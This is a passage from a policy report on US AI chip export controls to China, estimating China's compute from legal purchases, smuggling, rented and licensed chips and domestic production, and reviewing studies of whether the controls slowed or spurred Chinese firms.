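As with today's chip controls, nobody can observe what would have happened without these earlier restrictions. The Soviet Union might have built poor computers even without CoCom, and China might have built TaihuLight in 2016 regardless of what Intel was allowed to sell.

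Four years is a short lead among these cases, but it is several times longer than any lead in AI models that the United States now claims.

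## Counts of the chips that Chinese developers use

Nobody publishes a full count of the AI chips in China, so analysts estimate the total from company accounts, customs records, court papers and interviews with smugglers. Figures from Epoch AI imply that China had about 1.9 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and that smugglers had brought in roughly a third of them.

An H100-equivalent, or H100e, is the computing power of one Nvidia H100. Epoch AI measures it in 8-bit operations per second, so an H200 counts as one H100e, a B200 as about 2.5 and an H20 as about a seventh. Because the unit leaves out memory, it undervalues the H20 for running models.

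The total of 1.9 million comes from two figures in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The report says that almost 300,000 H100e equals a quarter of the chips China had bought legally or made itself, so those chips total about 1.2 million. Its median estimate for smuggled chips adds 660,000, or about 3% of the world's stock, which implies a world stock of around 22 million. These calculations use rounded figures and could easily be off by 10 or 15%.

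### Legal purchases and stockpiles

The H20 is the best documented of the chips China bought legally. Epoch AI reports that China imported almost $18 billion worth, the equivalent of about 220,000 H100s, between the chip's launch in 2024 and the licence requirement of April 2025. At seven H20s to one H100, that is about 1.5 million chips. A Bloomberg article that IEEE ComSoc republished gives an estimate of a million H20s sold in 2024 alone, which is consistent with that total.

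By these figures, Chinese companies paid about $82,000 per H100e. In two of the smuggling cases that Epoch AI lists, the H100s were worth about $25,000 each at the manufacturer's price. Anyone who bought H20s for training therefore paid more than three times the normal price of compute.

Chinese companies had also stocked up on A800s, H800s and other Nvidia chips before Washington restricted them. Those stockpiles and the chips that China makes itself account for the other million or so H100e.

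### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI estimated the flow of smuggled chips at two points: where they leave the legitimate supply chain and where buyers in China acquire them. It combined the two estimates, giving more weight to the first. It counted only hardware that crossed the border, so its figures exclude chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Epoch AI listed the cases of chip smuggling to China that prosecutors and journalists made public in 2024 and 2025. They involve about 157,000 chips, with computing power equivalent to 282,000 Nvidia H100s (H100e). Two cases account for nearly nine-tenths of that computing power. In the larger one, the US Justice Department accused employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia hardware to a front company that sent it on to China. Epoch AI estimates that this was about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100e. The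 indictment explicitly states only that $510 million worth reached China, but other passages imply that at least half of the total did.

The other large case is Megaspeed, a Singapore compute-rental company. It had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, according to press reports cited by Epoch AI, but Nvidia could account for only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI counts the missing 50,000 as equivalent to 111,000 H100s, but allows for the possibility that none of them went to China. No court had upheld either allegation when Epoch AI published the estimate in April 2026.

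Epoch AI then guesses that investigators and reporters have found about a quarter of all smuggling, partly because that is the detection rate for tax evasion, but it considers anything from 10 to 80% plausible. (One of its footnotes gives the upper figure as 60%.) If 150,000 of the alleged H100e really reached China, and that was a quarter of all smuggling, the total was 600,000. At a detection rate of 80% the total falls below 190,000, and at 10% it rises to 1.5 million. Epoch AI's simulation, which varies all the inputs at once, gives a median of 530,000 and a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million. Most of that range therefore comes from the detection rate, which nobody has measured.

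Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers of banned chips in China by the number of chips each one handles. In 2024 the Wall Street Journal found more than 70 distributors of banned chips, and the New York Times found nearly 100 shops. Some sellers had dozens of chips a month, while one described a single order of 2,000. Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 sellers in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, most of them handling between 200 and 12,000 chips a year, and added about a fifth for buyers who arrange their own imports. Its median estimate is 700,000 H100 equivalents, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

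Combining the two estimates gives the published figure of 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the top of that range, smuggled chips would make up most of China's compute. The combined range is narrower than either input range, partly because the simulation often combines a high draw from one estimate with a lower draw from the other. If both methods share the same errors, the range should be wider.

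Earlier estimates are lower but overlap with it. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) put the number of chips smuggled into China in 2024 alone at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000. At the median, smuggling supplied about a tenth of the training compute that China acquired that year, with a range of 1 to 40%. CNAS also found 132 listings for controlled chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. The sellers' stated stocks implied that about 100,000 H100s were on offer, though CNAS called these data patchy and probably unreliable.

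For the same year, Epoch AI estimates 169,000 chips. A ChinaTalk analyst arrived at 452,000 H100e through 2025, mainly because he assumed fewer Blackwell chips than Epoch AI did. Epoch AI thinks Blackwell chips made up about half of those smuggled that year. The agreement among the three estimates is less reassuring because ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure and Epoch AI borrowed much of the CNAS method for counting sales inside China.

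These cases count against FDD's claim that smuggled chips arrive in small, irregular batches. The $510 million of servers in the Supermicro indictment reached China in April and May 2025. At the average price in that case, they held about 16,000 chips. The Financial Times reported that one reseller handled almost $400 million worth of chips during the three months when Washington was refusing to license the H20. There are many small sellers too, but much of the volume seems to come from a few large operations, so a few successful prosecutions could reduce it considerably.

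### Customs records and seizures

Selling export-controlled chips is legal inside China, so smugglers have good reason to mislead customs officers in the country the chips leave but much less reason to mislead Chinese ones. In September 2026 Epoch AI compared Chinese and Malaysian customs records. Its *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* says the suspicious trade took place between April 2024 and June 2025.

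If the missing $3.2 billion bought chips at the prices in the Supermicro case, it represents about 180,000 H100e. This evidence is valuable because it doesn't depend on informers or prosecutors, but it is indirect. Two countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, such as goods passing through a third port, and Epoch AI claims only that the pattern is consistent with smuggling. Adding the 180,000 to the 282,000 from known cases could also count some servers twice.

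C4ADS (2026), a Washington group that investigates illicit trade, looked for individual transactions. It found that Chinese universities and research institutes bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million between July 2025 and January 2026. It also traced 50 shipments worth $13.4 million through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and mainland China. These sums are far smaller than the other estimates, which are in the billions. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents named explicitly and says its totals almost certainly understate the problem. Its findings are good evidence that several routes exist, but they can't be used to estimate the volume.

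Seizures are also small. In October 2026 Malaysian customs stopped 30 servers worth $12.2 million that were declared as electric components, according to the Associated Press' *Malaysia seizes servers with advanced AI chips suspected of violating export controls* (2026). Officials linked them to a group behind five such attempts, including one in June with 72 servers.

The best-documented recent case is a single rack in Shanghai that holds 72 Blackwell chips. Gigabyte, the Taiwanese company that assembled it, traced the serial numbers to a Malaysian customer that had received the rack legally in late 2025, according to The Rakyat Post's *Banned Nvidia Chips Found In China Came Through Malaysia* (2026). Gigabyte said it had obtained every permit and its contracts banned resale to restricted destinations. The rack amounts to only about 180 H100e, but the case matters because the seller's paperwork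 was apparently in order, so a check at export would have found nothing wrong.

Epoch AI's estimate stops at the end of 2025, and smuggling may have changed a good deal since. Epoch AI thinks the break-up of several large smuggling operations may have reduced it. Since the November rule, Nvidia has also reportedly told its manufacturing partners to pause server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia, which would cut off both smugglers and honest customers.

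### Chips rented abroad

Rented chips are harder to count, because they appear in another country's import figures and their owners rarely name their customers. The largest known example is ByteDance. Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted chips, China’s AI rise* cites a Wall Street Journal report of 36,000 Blackwell chips in Malaysia for ByteDance's use, costing more than $2.5 billion. They amount to about 90,000 H100e, equal to 5% of the estimated stock in China and more than a hundred times what the November rule lets a data centre provide to Chinese customers without a licence.

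Other reports describe how Chinese companies use rented chips but don't include counts. In March 2025 Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data, planning to build models there and take them home, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Fortune (2025) summarised. In July 2026 the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, of obtaining GB300 servers and using additional ones in Thailand.

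Counting the chips that Chinese companies rent abroad could substantially change the comparison between the United States and China. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. If the same shares applied to the world's stock at the end of 2025, the remaining 18% would be about 4 million H100e. To illustrate, if Chinese customers used a quarter of that, they would have about half as much compute again as China holds at home. Chinese companies also rent some data centres in the United States.

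### Traces of Blackwell in published models

In November 2026 Unemployment Labs, a non-profit group led by the former OpenAI researcher Will DePue, looked for traces of the hardware in the models themselves.

Before training begins, a developer fills a model's weights with random numbers. The numbers are not truly random. Given the same starting value, or seed, the Philox algorithm in the popular software PyTorch always produces the same sequence. The chip splits this work among its cores, each of which runs 2,048 parallel threads, as Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* explains. That gives these totals:

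Hopper: 132 cores × 2,048 = 270,336 threads

B200 or B300: 148 cores × 2,048 = 303,104 threads

GB200 or GB300: 152 cores × 2,048 = 311,296 threads

The number of threads determines where in the model each random number goes, much as the same pack of cards gives different hands when dealt to more players.

Training changes almost all of these numbers, but a few keep their starting values. For example, the weights for a word or symbol that never occurs in the training data may not change. DePue tried about 6 trillion combinations of seed and chip layout to find the ones that reproduced the unchanged values, according to Soha's *Phát hiện dấu vết chip NVIDIA Blackwell trong sáu mô hình AI*.

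Six models released since April 2026 match Blackwell chips. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and MiniMax-M3 match the B200 or B300. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1-Pro, and Ant Group's Ling-3.1-flash match the GB200 or GB300. Older models from the same companies match Hopper chips.

Unemployment Labs then tested the method on 24 models whose developers had disclosed their hardware, and the result agreed with the disclosure every time. It also repeated the calculation on real chips. A B300 reproduced 445 of 469 selected rows of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's weights bit for bit. Another 16 rows matched closely, and training had partly altered the other 8. An H100 reproduced none of the rows. *В китайских ИИ-моделях нашли отпечатки запрещённых Nvidia Blackwell* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT, describes the reverse result for the older DeepSeek-V3, where an H100 reproduced all 57,344 surviving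 values and a B300 could not. Chance cannot plausibly explain matches like these.

The remaining technical doubt is that an engineer could in principle configure AMD's MI300X to look like a chip with 148 or 152 cores. The researchers used the exact values of the weights to rule this out for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, and they consider it very unlikely for the other five models. The MI300X is also under export control, so even in that case the developers would have used restricted hardware.

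Outside checking has been limited. DePue says senior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed the results, but he has not named them. Soha cites a 14 November analysis which found that the public code covered only five sets of weights and did not include DeepSeek-V4-Pro or Kimi K3.1-Pro. The analysis also found that no outside group had fully repeated the tests on physical chips.

The study also proves less than some headlines claimed. It identifies the chips that produced the starting weights, but a developer could have moved the model to other chips for training without difficulty. The study's report, quoted in The Vanguard USA, says the match "supports, without proving, the inference that Blackwell also performed the training". That inference is reasonable, since a developer would have little reason to set up a model on one kind of chip and train it on another.

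The weights also can't show where the chips were, who owned them or whether anyone broke the law. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (December 2025) relayed a report, based on unnamed sources, that DeepSeek was using smuggled Blackwell chips for its next model. The study is consistent with that report, but it would be equally consistent with the use of rented chips in Malaysia. Whether such renting was legal is disputed.

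Unemployment Labs estimated that Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro each needed thousands of Blackwell chips for two to three months. Press accounts differ on the exact numbers, and the researchers say they are not confident in their own counts, which depend on guesses about the amount of training data and how efficiently the chips ran. A cluster of 5,000 Blackwells, for example, provides about 12,500 H100e, less than 1% of China's estimated stock. Either smuggling on the scale Epoch AI describes or ByteDance's rented chips in Malaysia could supply many such clusters.

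Older chips are still in wide use. The survey's latest models from Alibaba, Zhipu, Tencent, Xiaomi and StepFun all match Hopper chips. The method cannot distinguish an H800 bought legally in 2023 from a smuggled H100 or a licensed H200, because all three have the same number of cores.

### H200s sold under licence

On 19 November 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee published normally confidential licensing data for December 2025 to May 2026. Nvidia and AMD had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China, and BIS had approved more than 879,000, according to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026).

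The approved chips would have greatly increased China's compute. The H200 and AMD's MI325X are each at least as powerful as an H100, so 879,000 of them would provide more compute than Epoch AI's median estimate for all smuggling through 2025, and almost half as much as China's stock at the end of that year. The full 3.4 million would nearly have tripled the stock. McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations calculated that exporting three million H200s in 2026 would give China more compute than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029.

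BIS approved 75,000 of the about 950,000 chips Alibaba requested but gave Tencent, Baidu and the carmaker BYD everything they asked for, according to Eastland and Ford's *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba*. Tencent was allowed 150,000, although it had been on the Pentagon's list of companies with alleged military links since January 2025. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia could send 75,000 chips each to Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent, and that AMD could send 75,000 to the ride-hailing company Didi. The repeated figure looks like an unwritten limit on how many chips one supplier could sell to one customer.

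Far fewer chips arrived. The committee's documents list the orders as "not shipped". In July 2026 Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told the committee that exports had begun but were "very few", according to The Standard's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*. Nvidia's sales of H200s in China then rose to $2.4 billion in the three months to October, about 2.2% of its data-centre revenue. The share was under 1% in the previous quarter, when Beijing first let companies buy the chips.

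At $25,000 a chip, $2.4 billion buys roughly 96,000 H200s. If the previous quarter brought in at most $1.1 billion, the total for both quarters is no more than about 140,000 chips, or a sixth of the number approved. A higher price would mean fewer chips. This count excludes AMD's deliveries, but there is no sign that they were large.

On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, told investors that the company was no longer shipping licensed Hopper chips to China and had left them out of its forecasts. She gave no reason, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. The licensing policy added perhaps 7% to China's stock when it could have added nearly half. Nvidia says that review and licensing took more than six months, Beijing was slow to permit purchases, and the company finally stopped selling. Because the rule would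 have allowed much more, the small total is weak evidence of what would happen if sales resumed.

### Chips made in China

Chinese manufacturers are doing well by sales and by number of chips. Huawei expects about $12 billion of revenue from AI chips in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60%* reports that the market researcher IDC counted 4 million AI processors sold in China in 2025, with 1.65 million from Chinese companies and 2.2 million from Nvidia. Nvidia says it had 95% of the market before the controls.

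Counts of processors are a poor measure of computing power. A B200 does as much arithmetic as about 17 H20s, but each chip counts as one. Epoch AI measured compute instead and estimated that Huawei would produce less than 4% as much as Nvidia in 2026. It thinks this could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory. McGuire's figures are similar, at 5% in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. The percentage falls in both forecasts because Nvidia's output grows faster than Huawei's.

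The two companies' revenues support these estimates. If $2.4 billion was 2.2% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the quarter to October, that revenue was about $109 billion. Huawei's AI chips bring in about a ninth as much in a full year.

Fabrication is the first of two bottlenecks that hold Huawei back. SMIC makes Huawei's chips with a 7-nanometre process, a generation that TSMC was using for mass production in 2018, and SMIC's factories can barely keep up with orders. TSMC itself, which US authorities were investigating in 2025, made some of Huawei's earlier chips, so Huawei's past sales make Chinese factories look more capable than they are. Huawei is trying to build a complete supply chain of its own. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, reports that Huawei has bought over $9 billion of chipmaking tools, some for production and some to take apart and copy, and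 has created a toolmaker called SiCarrier.

The second bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which Epoch AI considers the tighter one for now. Its estimate of under 4% already includes stockpiles of foreign memory, smuggled memory and slower substitutes. Futurum's *Escape Velocity* is more optimistic about CXMT, the main Chinese memory maker. It says CXMT is shipping high-bandwidth memory equivalent to what South Korea's SK Hynix sold in volume in 2024 and that the next generation will follow in 2027, which would put China one product cycle behind.

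Both can be right, since a company can master a product long before it makes enough of it. Epoch AI's forecast of 1% is the more likely of the two to be wrong, because it assumes that Chinese memory remains scarce. If CXMT supplies Huawei with memory in quantity during 2027, the forecast will be too low, and fabrication will limit chip production more than memory does.

Chinese developers use domestic chips mostly for running models. Epoch AI (2026) studied 1,604 job advertisements from Chinese AI companies and concluded that they use domestic chips fairly often to serve users but rarely for the main training of large models. CNAS found that only two of 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025 had used Chinese chips for training. There are more exceptions now. Zhipu says that it trained its image generator GLM-Image entirely on domestic chips, and the delivery company Meituan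 says that it trained its LongCat-2.0 model on clusters of specialised chips that it developed itself.

### The ratio of American to Chinese compute

Epoch AI's October 2026 figures, which include Chinese-made chips, put the American share of compute at 72% and China's at 10%, a ratio of about seven to one. At the end of 2025, the total stock was 22 million H100e, of which China had 1.9 million. If the American share was also 72%, the United States had about 16 million H100e, about 8.5 times as much as China.

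The table shows how this ratio depends on which chips one counts. The last column converts the ratio into a lag using the formula from the theory of leads, assuming that effective compute grows 30-fold a year on both sides. The rows for rented and licensed chips are hypothetical additions to the stock at the end of 2025.

| Chips counted for China | Total (million H100e) | US advantage | Implied lag |
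|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases and Chinese-made chips only | 1.2 | 13 to 1 | 9 months |
| With smuggled chips, low estimate | 1.5 | 11 to 1 | 8 months |
| With smuggled chips, median | 1.9 | 8.5 to 1 | 8 months |
| With smuggled chips, high estimate | 2.8 | 6 to 1 | 6 months |
| Median, plus a quarter of the compute in other countries | 2.9 | 6 to 1 | 6 months |
| Median, plus all 879,000 licensed chips | 2.7 | 6 to 1 | 6 months |
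| Median, plus all 3.4 million chips requested | 5.3 | 3 to 1 | 4 months |

Smuggling is the largest uncertainty about the chips already in China, but ending it completely would have added only a month or two to the lag at the median. Unrestricted H200 sales would have done more to close the gap than all known and suspected smuggling. Removing the H20s would raise the ratio only to about 10 to 1. The contribution of Chinese-made chips is harder to isolate. They don't make up all of the remaining million H100e, but if they did, removing them would leave China with a ratio of 18 to 1 and a lag of about 10 months.

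A ratio of stocks also leaves out how fast each side is adding chips. Licensed sales have stopped, Huawei is short of memory, and the November rule targets rented compute, so China's total should grow more slowly than America's in 2027 unless smuggling makes up the difference. The lag would then lengthen each year, as it does in the formula when growth is unequal.

The distribution of the chips also matters. At the end of 2025, the American laboratory xAI alone had about as much compute as all the chips that Epoch AI thinks smugglers had brought into China. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre in the world. Chinese developers have still gathered enough Blackwells somewhere to start training six models on them. Their shortage of chips is more likely to limit how many experiments they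 can run and how many users they can serve than to prevent any single training run of the current size.

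## Firm studies and testimony: did the controls slow China or spur it?

Counting China's chips doesn't show how many it would have had if Washington had never restricted sales. Without the controls, Chinese developers would probably have bought far more from Nvidia, and Chinese chipmakers would have had fewer customers and perhaps less state money. The controls could therefore have slowed China's AI companies while helping its chip companies.

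### What a comparison of firms can show

Economists usually approach such a question with a method called difference-in-differences. They compare how restricted firms changed with how similar unrestricted firms changed over the same years:

effect = change in restricted firms − change in comparison firms

If restricted firms' revenue grew by 5% while that of similar firms grew by 20%, the restriction reduced their growth by about 15 percentage points, even though their revenue still rose. This estimate is valid only if both groups would have grown at the same rate without the restriction. That is a strong assumption here, because BIS chooses its targets for their strategic importance.

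The chip rules since October 2022 apply to every buyer in China, so there is no group of Chinese AI laboratories still free to buy H100s to compare with the restricted ones. Economists have instead studied the Entity List, which restricts some firms and spares others. *Securing Technological Leadership?* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a Federal Reserve Bank of New York paper, studied American companies whose Chinese customers BIS had blacklisted. On the Chinese side, *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) measured revenue and jobs. *Technological Decoupling?* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024), a World Bank paper, counted patents, and *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D* (Hayakawa and Yang, 2025) examined research spending. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studied an earlier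 rule, from 2007, that required licences for certain goods if the Chinese buyer might put them to military use.

| Study | Restriction | Firms studied | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crosignani and colleagues | BIS blacklists, 2010–2022 | 156 American suppliers of blacklisted firms | Similar American exporters to China whose customers were not blacklisted |
| Albertson and colleagues | Entity List, data for 2012–2024 | 149 blacklisted Chinese firms | Similar Chinese firms that BIS had not blacklisted, or not yet |
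| Cao and colleagues | Entity List, additions of 2013–2019 | Blacklisted Chinese firms that file patents | Firms in the same sector with similar patent histories |
| Hayakawa and Yang | Entity List, additions of 2018–2022 | Blacklisted firms on the Shanghai and Shenzhen stock exchanges | Firms with similar productivity, ownership and subsidies |
| Liu and colleagues | The 2007 rule | Chinese importers of 59 restricted kinds of goods | Importers of 18 kinds that BIS dropped from its draft |

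Blacklisting cuts a firm off from nearly all American goods, while the chip rules withhold a few products from everyone in China, so even a perfect estimate of the harm to a blacklisted firm would not measure the harm the chip rules do to China.

### Revenue and jobs at blacklisted firms

Blacklisting seems to shrink Chinese firms a great deal. Albertson and colleagues at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, found that it cut revenue by 58%, total assets by 36% and employment by 33% on average. The losses of revenue and jobs were still growing five years later. The fall in revenue is surprisingly large, since the list restricts what a firm can buy, not what it can sell. The researchers suggest that the firms' products got worse, customers became nervous, or the firms could no longer fill their orders.

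The study found no significant effect on solvency, but its sample makes that result almost inevitable. It includes only firms with at least three years of accounts after blacklisting, so a firm that failed quickly would not appear. Only 149 of the 1,227 Chinese names on the list had enough data. The study also could not detect whether a firm had moved its business to a new company that BIS hadn't blacklisted, in which case some of the recorded loss would just be business that had moved.

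Hayakawa and Yang found a much smaller loss of about 6% of assets in the first year, and with a second method they found no significant loss. The firms they studied had access to the stock market, which may have helped. The firms in the MITRE study had average revenue of only about 700 million yuan (roughly $100 million) before BIS blacklisted them.

A blacklisted company can also lose more than China does, because its customers may switch to a Chinese competitor. If that competitor is in the comparison group, its gain makes the measured damage even larger.

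### Research spending and patents

The studies disagree most about research. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* finds that blacklisting raised Chinese manufacturers' research spending, relative to their size, by 16.58% in the following year. *The Impact of U.S. Entity List on Enterprise Innovation in China* also finds more research spending and patent applications.

Hayakawa and Yang object that research intensity can rise simply because a firm shrinks. If a firm keeps spending 5 on research while its assets fall from 100 to 94, its intensity rises from 5% to 5.3%. In their own sample, research spending did not change significantly. But their objection can explain only part of the other result, because a 6% fall in assets raises the ratio by about 6%, well short of 16.58%.

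They also found that government subsidies to blacklisted firms rose by about 23%. The increase went to firms whose licence applications faced a presumption of denial, while firms under case-by-case review stockpiled parts. Subsidies and stockpiles may explain why research continued, but the study covers firms only until the year after blacklisting, when neither might have run out yet.

Huawei's research budget grew more slowly after BIS blacklisted the company in 2019 than before. It grew by about 19% a year from 2015 to 2018, and by about 12% a year from 2018 to 2022, rising from 101.5 billion yuan to 161.5 billion over those last four years. Huawei is the usual example of a company that responded to American pressure with more research, but the increase alone is poor evidence that the blacklist spurred research.

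The patent results in the World Bank study are more negative. Cao and colleagues found 182 blacklisted firms in patent records and estimate that blacklisting cut a firm's applications by 9.9%, or by 14.0% when patents are weighted by later citations. The entire decline came from firms that had previously worked with American inventors. Firms without such ties may even have filed more patents, and the most inventive firms lost less than others. If the same holds in AI, controls would least hurt a laboratory that already trains its own staff and develops its own methods.

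The best statistical evidence that restrictions spur innovation comes from the 2007 rule. Liu and colleagues found that importers of the restricted goods bought 89.5% less of them from the United States and 55.4% less worldwide, so other countries did not make up the difference. The importers then raised their research spending by 49.1% and their patent applications by 41.3%. Among their Chinese suppliers, patent applications related to the restricted goods rose by 361%, from a very low base of about two a year for every hundred suppliers to about nine.

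These effects are large, but some are fragile. When each importer was matched with a more similar firm, the increase in research spending was no longer statistically significant, though the increase in patents was. BIS had dropped the 18 kinds of goods for reasons that could have affected the results, including their military value and whether other countries sold them. The data on suppliers date from 2014, so they may include firms that became suppliers because they had learned to make the restricted goods.

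The two patent results can both be right. The 2007 rule cut firms off from a few inputs, but they could still buy most other things and work with anyone, so their engineers had a specific problem to solve. Blacklisting also drove away people who might have helped solve such problems. Like the 2007 rule, the chip controls withhold particular products, but they also withhold the machines needed to make substitutes. Chinese engineers may well be trying harder as a result but achieving less than the importers of 2007 did.

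### The cost to American suppliers

Critics of the controls often cite the New York Fed paper. Crosignani and colleagues found that when BIS blacklisted a Chinese company, its American suppliers' share prices fell 2.5% more than market movements would imply over the next 20 trading days. This extra decline was worth $857 million for the average supplier and about $130 billion for all 156 combined. Over the following three years, the suppliers' revenue was 8.6% lower and their employment 6.6% lower than those of similar exporters. The suppliers also became more likely to drop Chinese customers that BIS had not blacklisted, and they did not make up for the lost business with new customers at home or in friendly countries.

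The estimates for revenue and employment leave out 17 suppliers whose largest share-price fall came after a later blacklisting of the same customer. The exclusion was meant to focus on events that mattered to each supplier, but it may also make the average damage look larger. Including the 17 gave similar but less precise results.

The finding about new customers does not apply well to AI chips. Nvidia's data-centre revenue kept growing with almost no sales to China, because buyers elsewhere wanted all the chips it could supply. Huang's argument that lost Chinese sales deprive American research of funding would be stronger in a slump. The Fed paper found no significant fall in the suppliers' capital investment, and *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a CSIS study that found no harm to innovation at the thirty firms it examined.

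The same paper also found that blacklisted Chinese firms replaced American suppliers with Chinese ones, and that their total number of suppliers hardly changed. Non-American companies that already sold to them earned more. bne IntelliNews' *US export controls on technology to China have failed and backfired* (2024) concludes from this that the policy failed. But the number of suppliers doesn't measure the quality of what they supply. A firm that replaces its Nvidia chip supplier with a supplier of slower Chinese chips has as many suppliers as before but less compute.

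### What Chinese developers say about shortage

Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that his company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. He also estimated that Chinese developers might need four times as much compute as the best foreign ones to get the same result. He attributed the gap to less efficient methods and less efficient use of data, each of which doubled the compute needed.

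DeepSeek's technical papers describe the shortage in more detail. The company trained its V3 model in 2024 on 2,048 H800s, the chips with slower links. Its engineers set aside 20 of each chip's 132 cores to manage traffic between chips, which their report says limits calculation speed. A year later, the DeepSeek-V3.2 paper said that the model knew less about the world than the leading proprietary models because it was trained with less compute, and that the company planned to use more.

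In January 2026 several of China's best-known AI researchers discussed China's chances of catching up with the United States at a conference in Beijing. Lin Junyang, then the technical head of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance that a Chinese company would overtake the leading American ones within three to five years at 20% or less. He said American laboratories could spend large amounts of compute on research for the next generation, while his team used most of its compute to serve customers. Tang Jie, the founder of Zhipu, said the gap with the United States might be widening. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist, was more hopeful but thought much depended on whether China could make its own advanced lithography machines.

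These people have reasons to exaggerate the chip shortage. They can blame it for a disappointing model and cite it when they ask for subsidies or permission to import chips. A company with smuggled chips would also want to understate how many it has. But some of the remarks went against the speaker's interest. Tang made his the week Zhipu went public in Hong Kong, when investors would rather have heard that it was catching up. Lin's complaint also fits the chip counts.

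Service interruptions are consistent with the complaints. An Asia Society opinion article that favours tighter controls reports that Zhipu had to cap new sign-ups for its coding service at 20% of their previous daily number after demand for its GLM-4.7 model overwhelmed its servers. DeepSeek has also had frequent disruptions. These signs are ambiguous, because popular American services run short of chips too, and Anthropic put weekly limits on its coding tool in 2025. But an American company short of chips can order more of the best ones, while a Chinese company has to smuggle them, rent them abroad or use weaker ones.

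None of these statements shows how much better Chinese models would have been with more chips, because even developers who know what they lack can only guess what they would have done with it.

### What companies buy and what Beijing allows

Purchases are better evidence than complaints, because a company that pays a high price for something presumably needs it. Chinese companies bought H20s at well above the normal price of training compute, ByteDance rented Blackwell chips in Malaysia, and Alibaba asked for far more licensed chips than BIS would approve. Few would have done this if Huawei's chips had worked equally well for them.

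Beijing has been less eager to buy. In July 2025, two weeks after Washington promised to license the H20 again, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in the chip. Officials then urged companies to avoid it. In September, according to the Financial Times, they told the largest technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another chip Nvidia had made for China. When Washington opened the way for H200 exports in January 2026, Chinese officials told customs agents not to let the chip in, Reuters reported. By August Beijing was allowing some purchases case by case.

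Beijing more likely imposed its restrictions to guarantee Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers a market than because China no longer needed American chips. The behaviour of Chinese companies suggests that they still need them. A new factory improves by producing in volume, and customers who find faults help improve the next design. Beijing was apparently willing to make its AI companies wait for compute so that its chip companies could grow.

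Huang was probably right that Chinese companies would choose Nvidia's chips over Huawei's, since otherwise Beijing would have had no reason to intervene. But the intervention also undermines his case for selling chips to China. Washington can't keep China dependent just by offering good chips, because Beijing can refuse to let its companies rely on them, as it did here.

The case-by-case policy suggests a compromise in which Beijing lets companies import what Chinese factories cannot yet replace. It also gives Beijing partial control over how much China imports, so the small number of H200s that arrived in 2026 can't be attributed entirely to American policy.

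Moonshot reportedly cancelled a chip lease after the November 2026 rule on remote access. If it did so because of the rule, the controls affected a leading developer within weeks. But this is only one case, and the company may have found compute elsewhere.

### Did the controls backfire?

One version of the claim that the controls backfired is that the shortage led Chinese developers to do more with less. In *Whack-a-Chip*, Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) argue that Tencent's use of H20s for its large Hunyuan model reflects efficiency gains that have eroded the American advantage. DeepSeek's work on the H800's slow link is another example.

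Shortage probably did direct Chinese engineers towards such problems, but it isn't the only cause of efficient methods. American laboratories, which have many more chips, also look for ways to save compute. Chinese developers have also published many of their methods, so American competitors can apply them on more chips. Tencent's example is weak because the H20 was legal to sell when Gupta and colleagues wrote. The company's success with that chip is as much evidence of where BIS had set the threshold as of what a real shortage would do.

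The other version concerns chips. Caixin Global's *Why US Chip Curbs on China Could Backfire* (2024) notes that China's share of the world's chip supply has grown despite the controls. Within China, where Nvidia says it once had almost the whole market, Chinese companies sold about 41% of the AI processors in 2025. But the Asia Society article says, as FDD does, that China's drive for self-sufficiency began years before the controls, and adds that Chinese chips are still much worse. It says SMIC's most advanced process costs 40 to 50% more than TSMC's equivalent, and that its yield, the share of chips that work, is about a third of TSMC's. If the extra cost applies to each wafer, a working chip costs SMIC more than four times as much to make as it costs TSMC.

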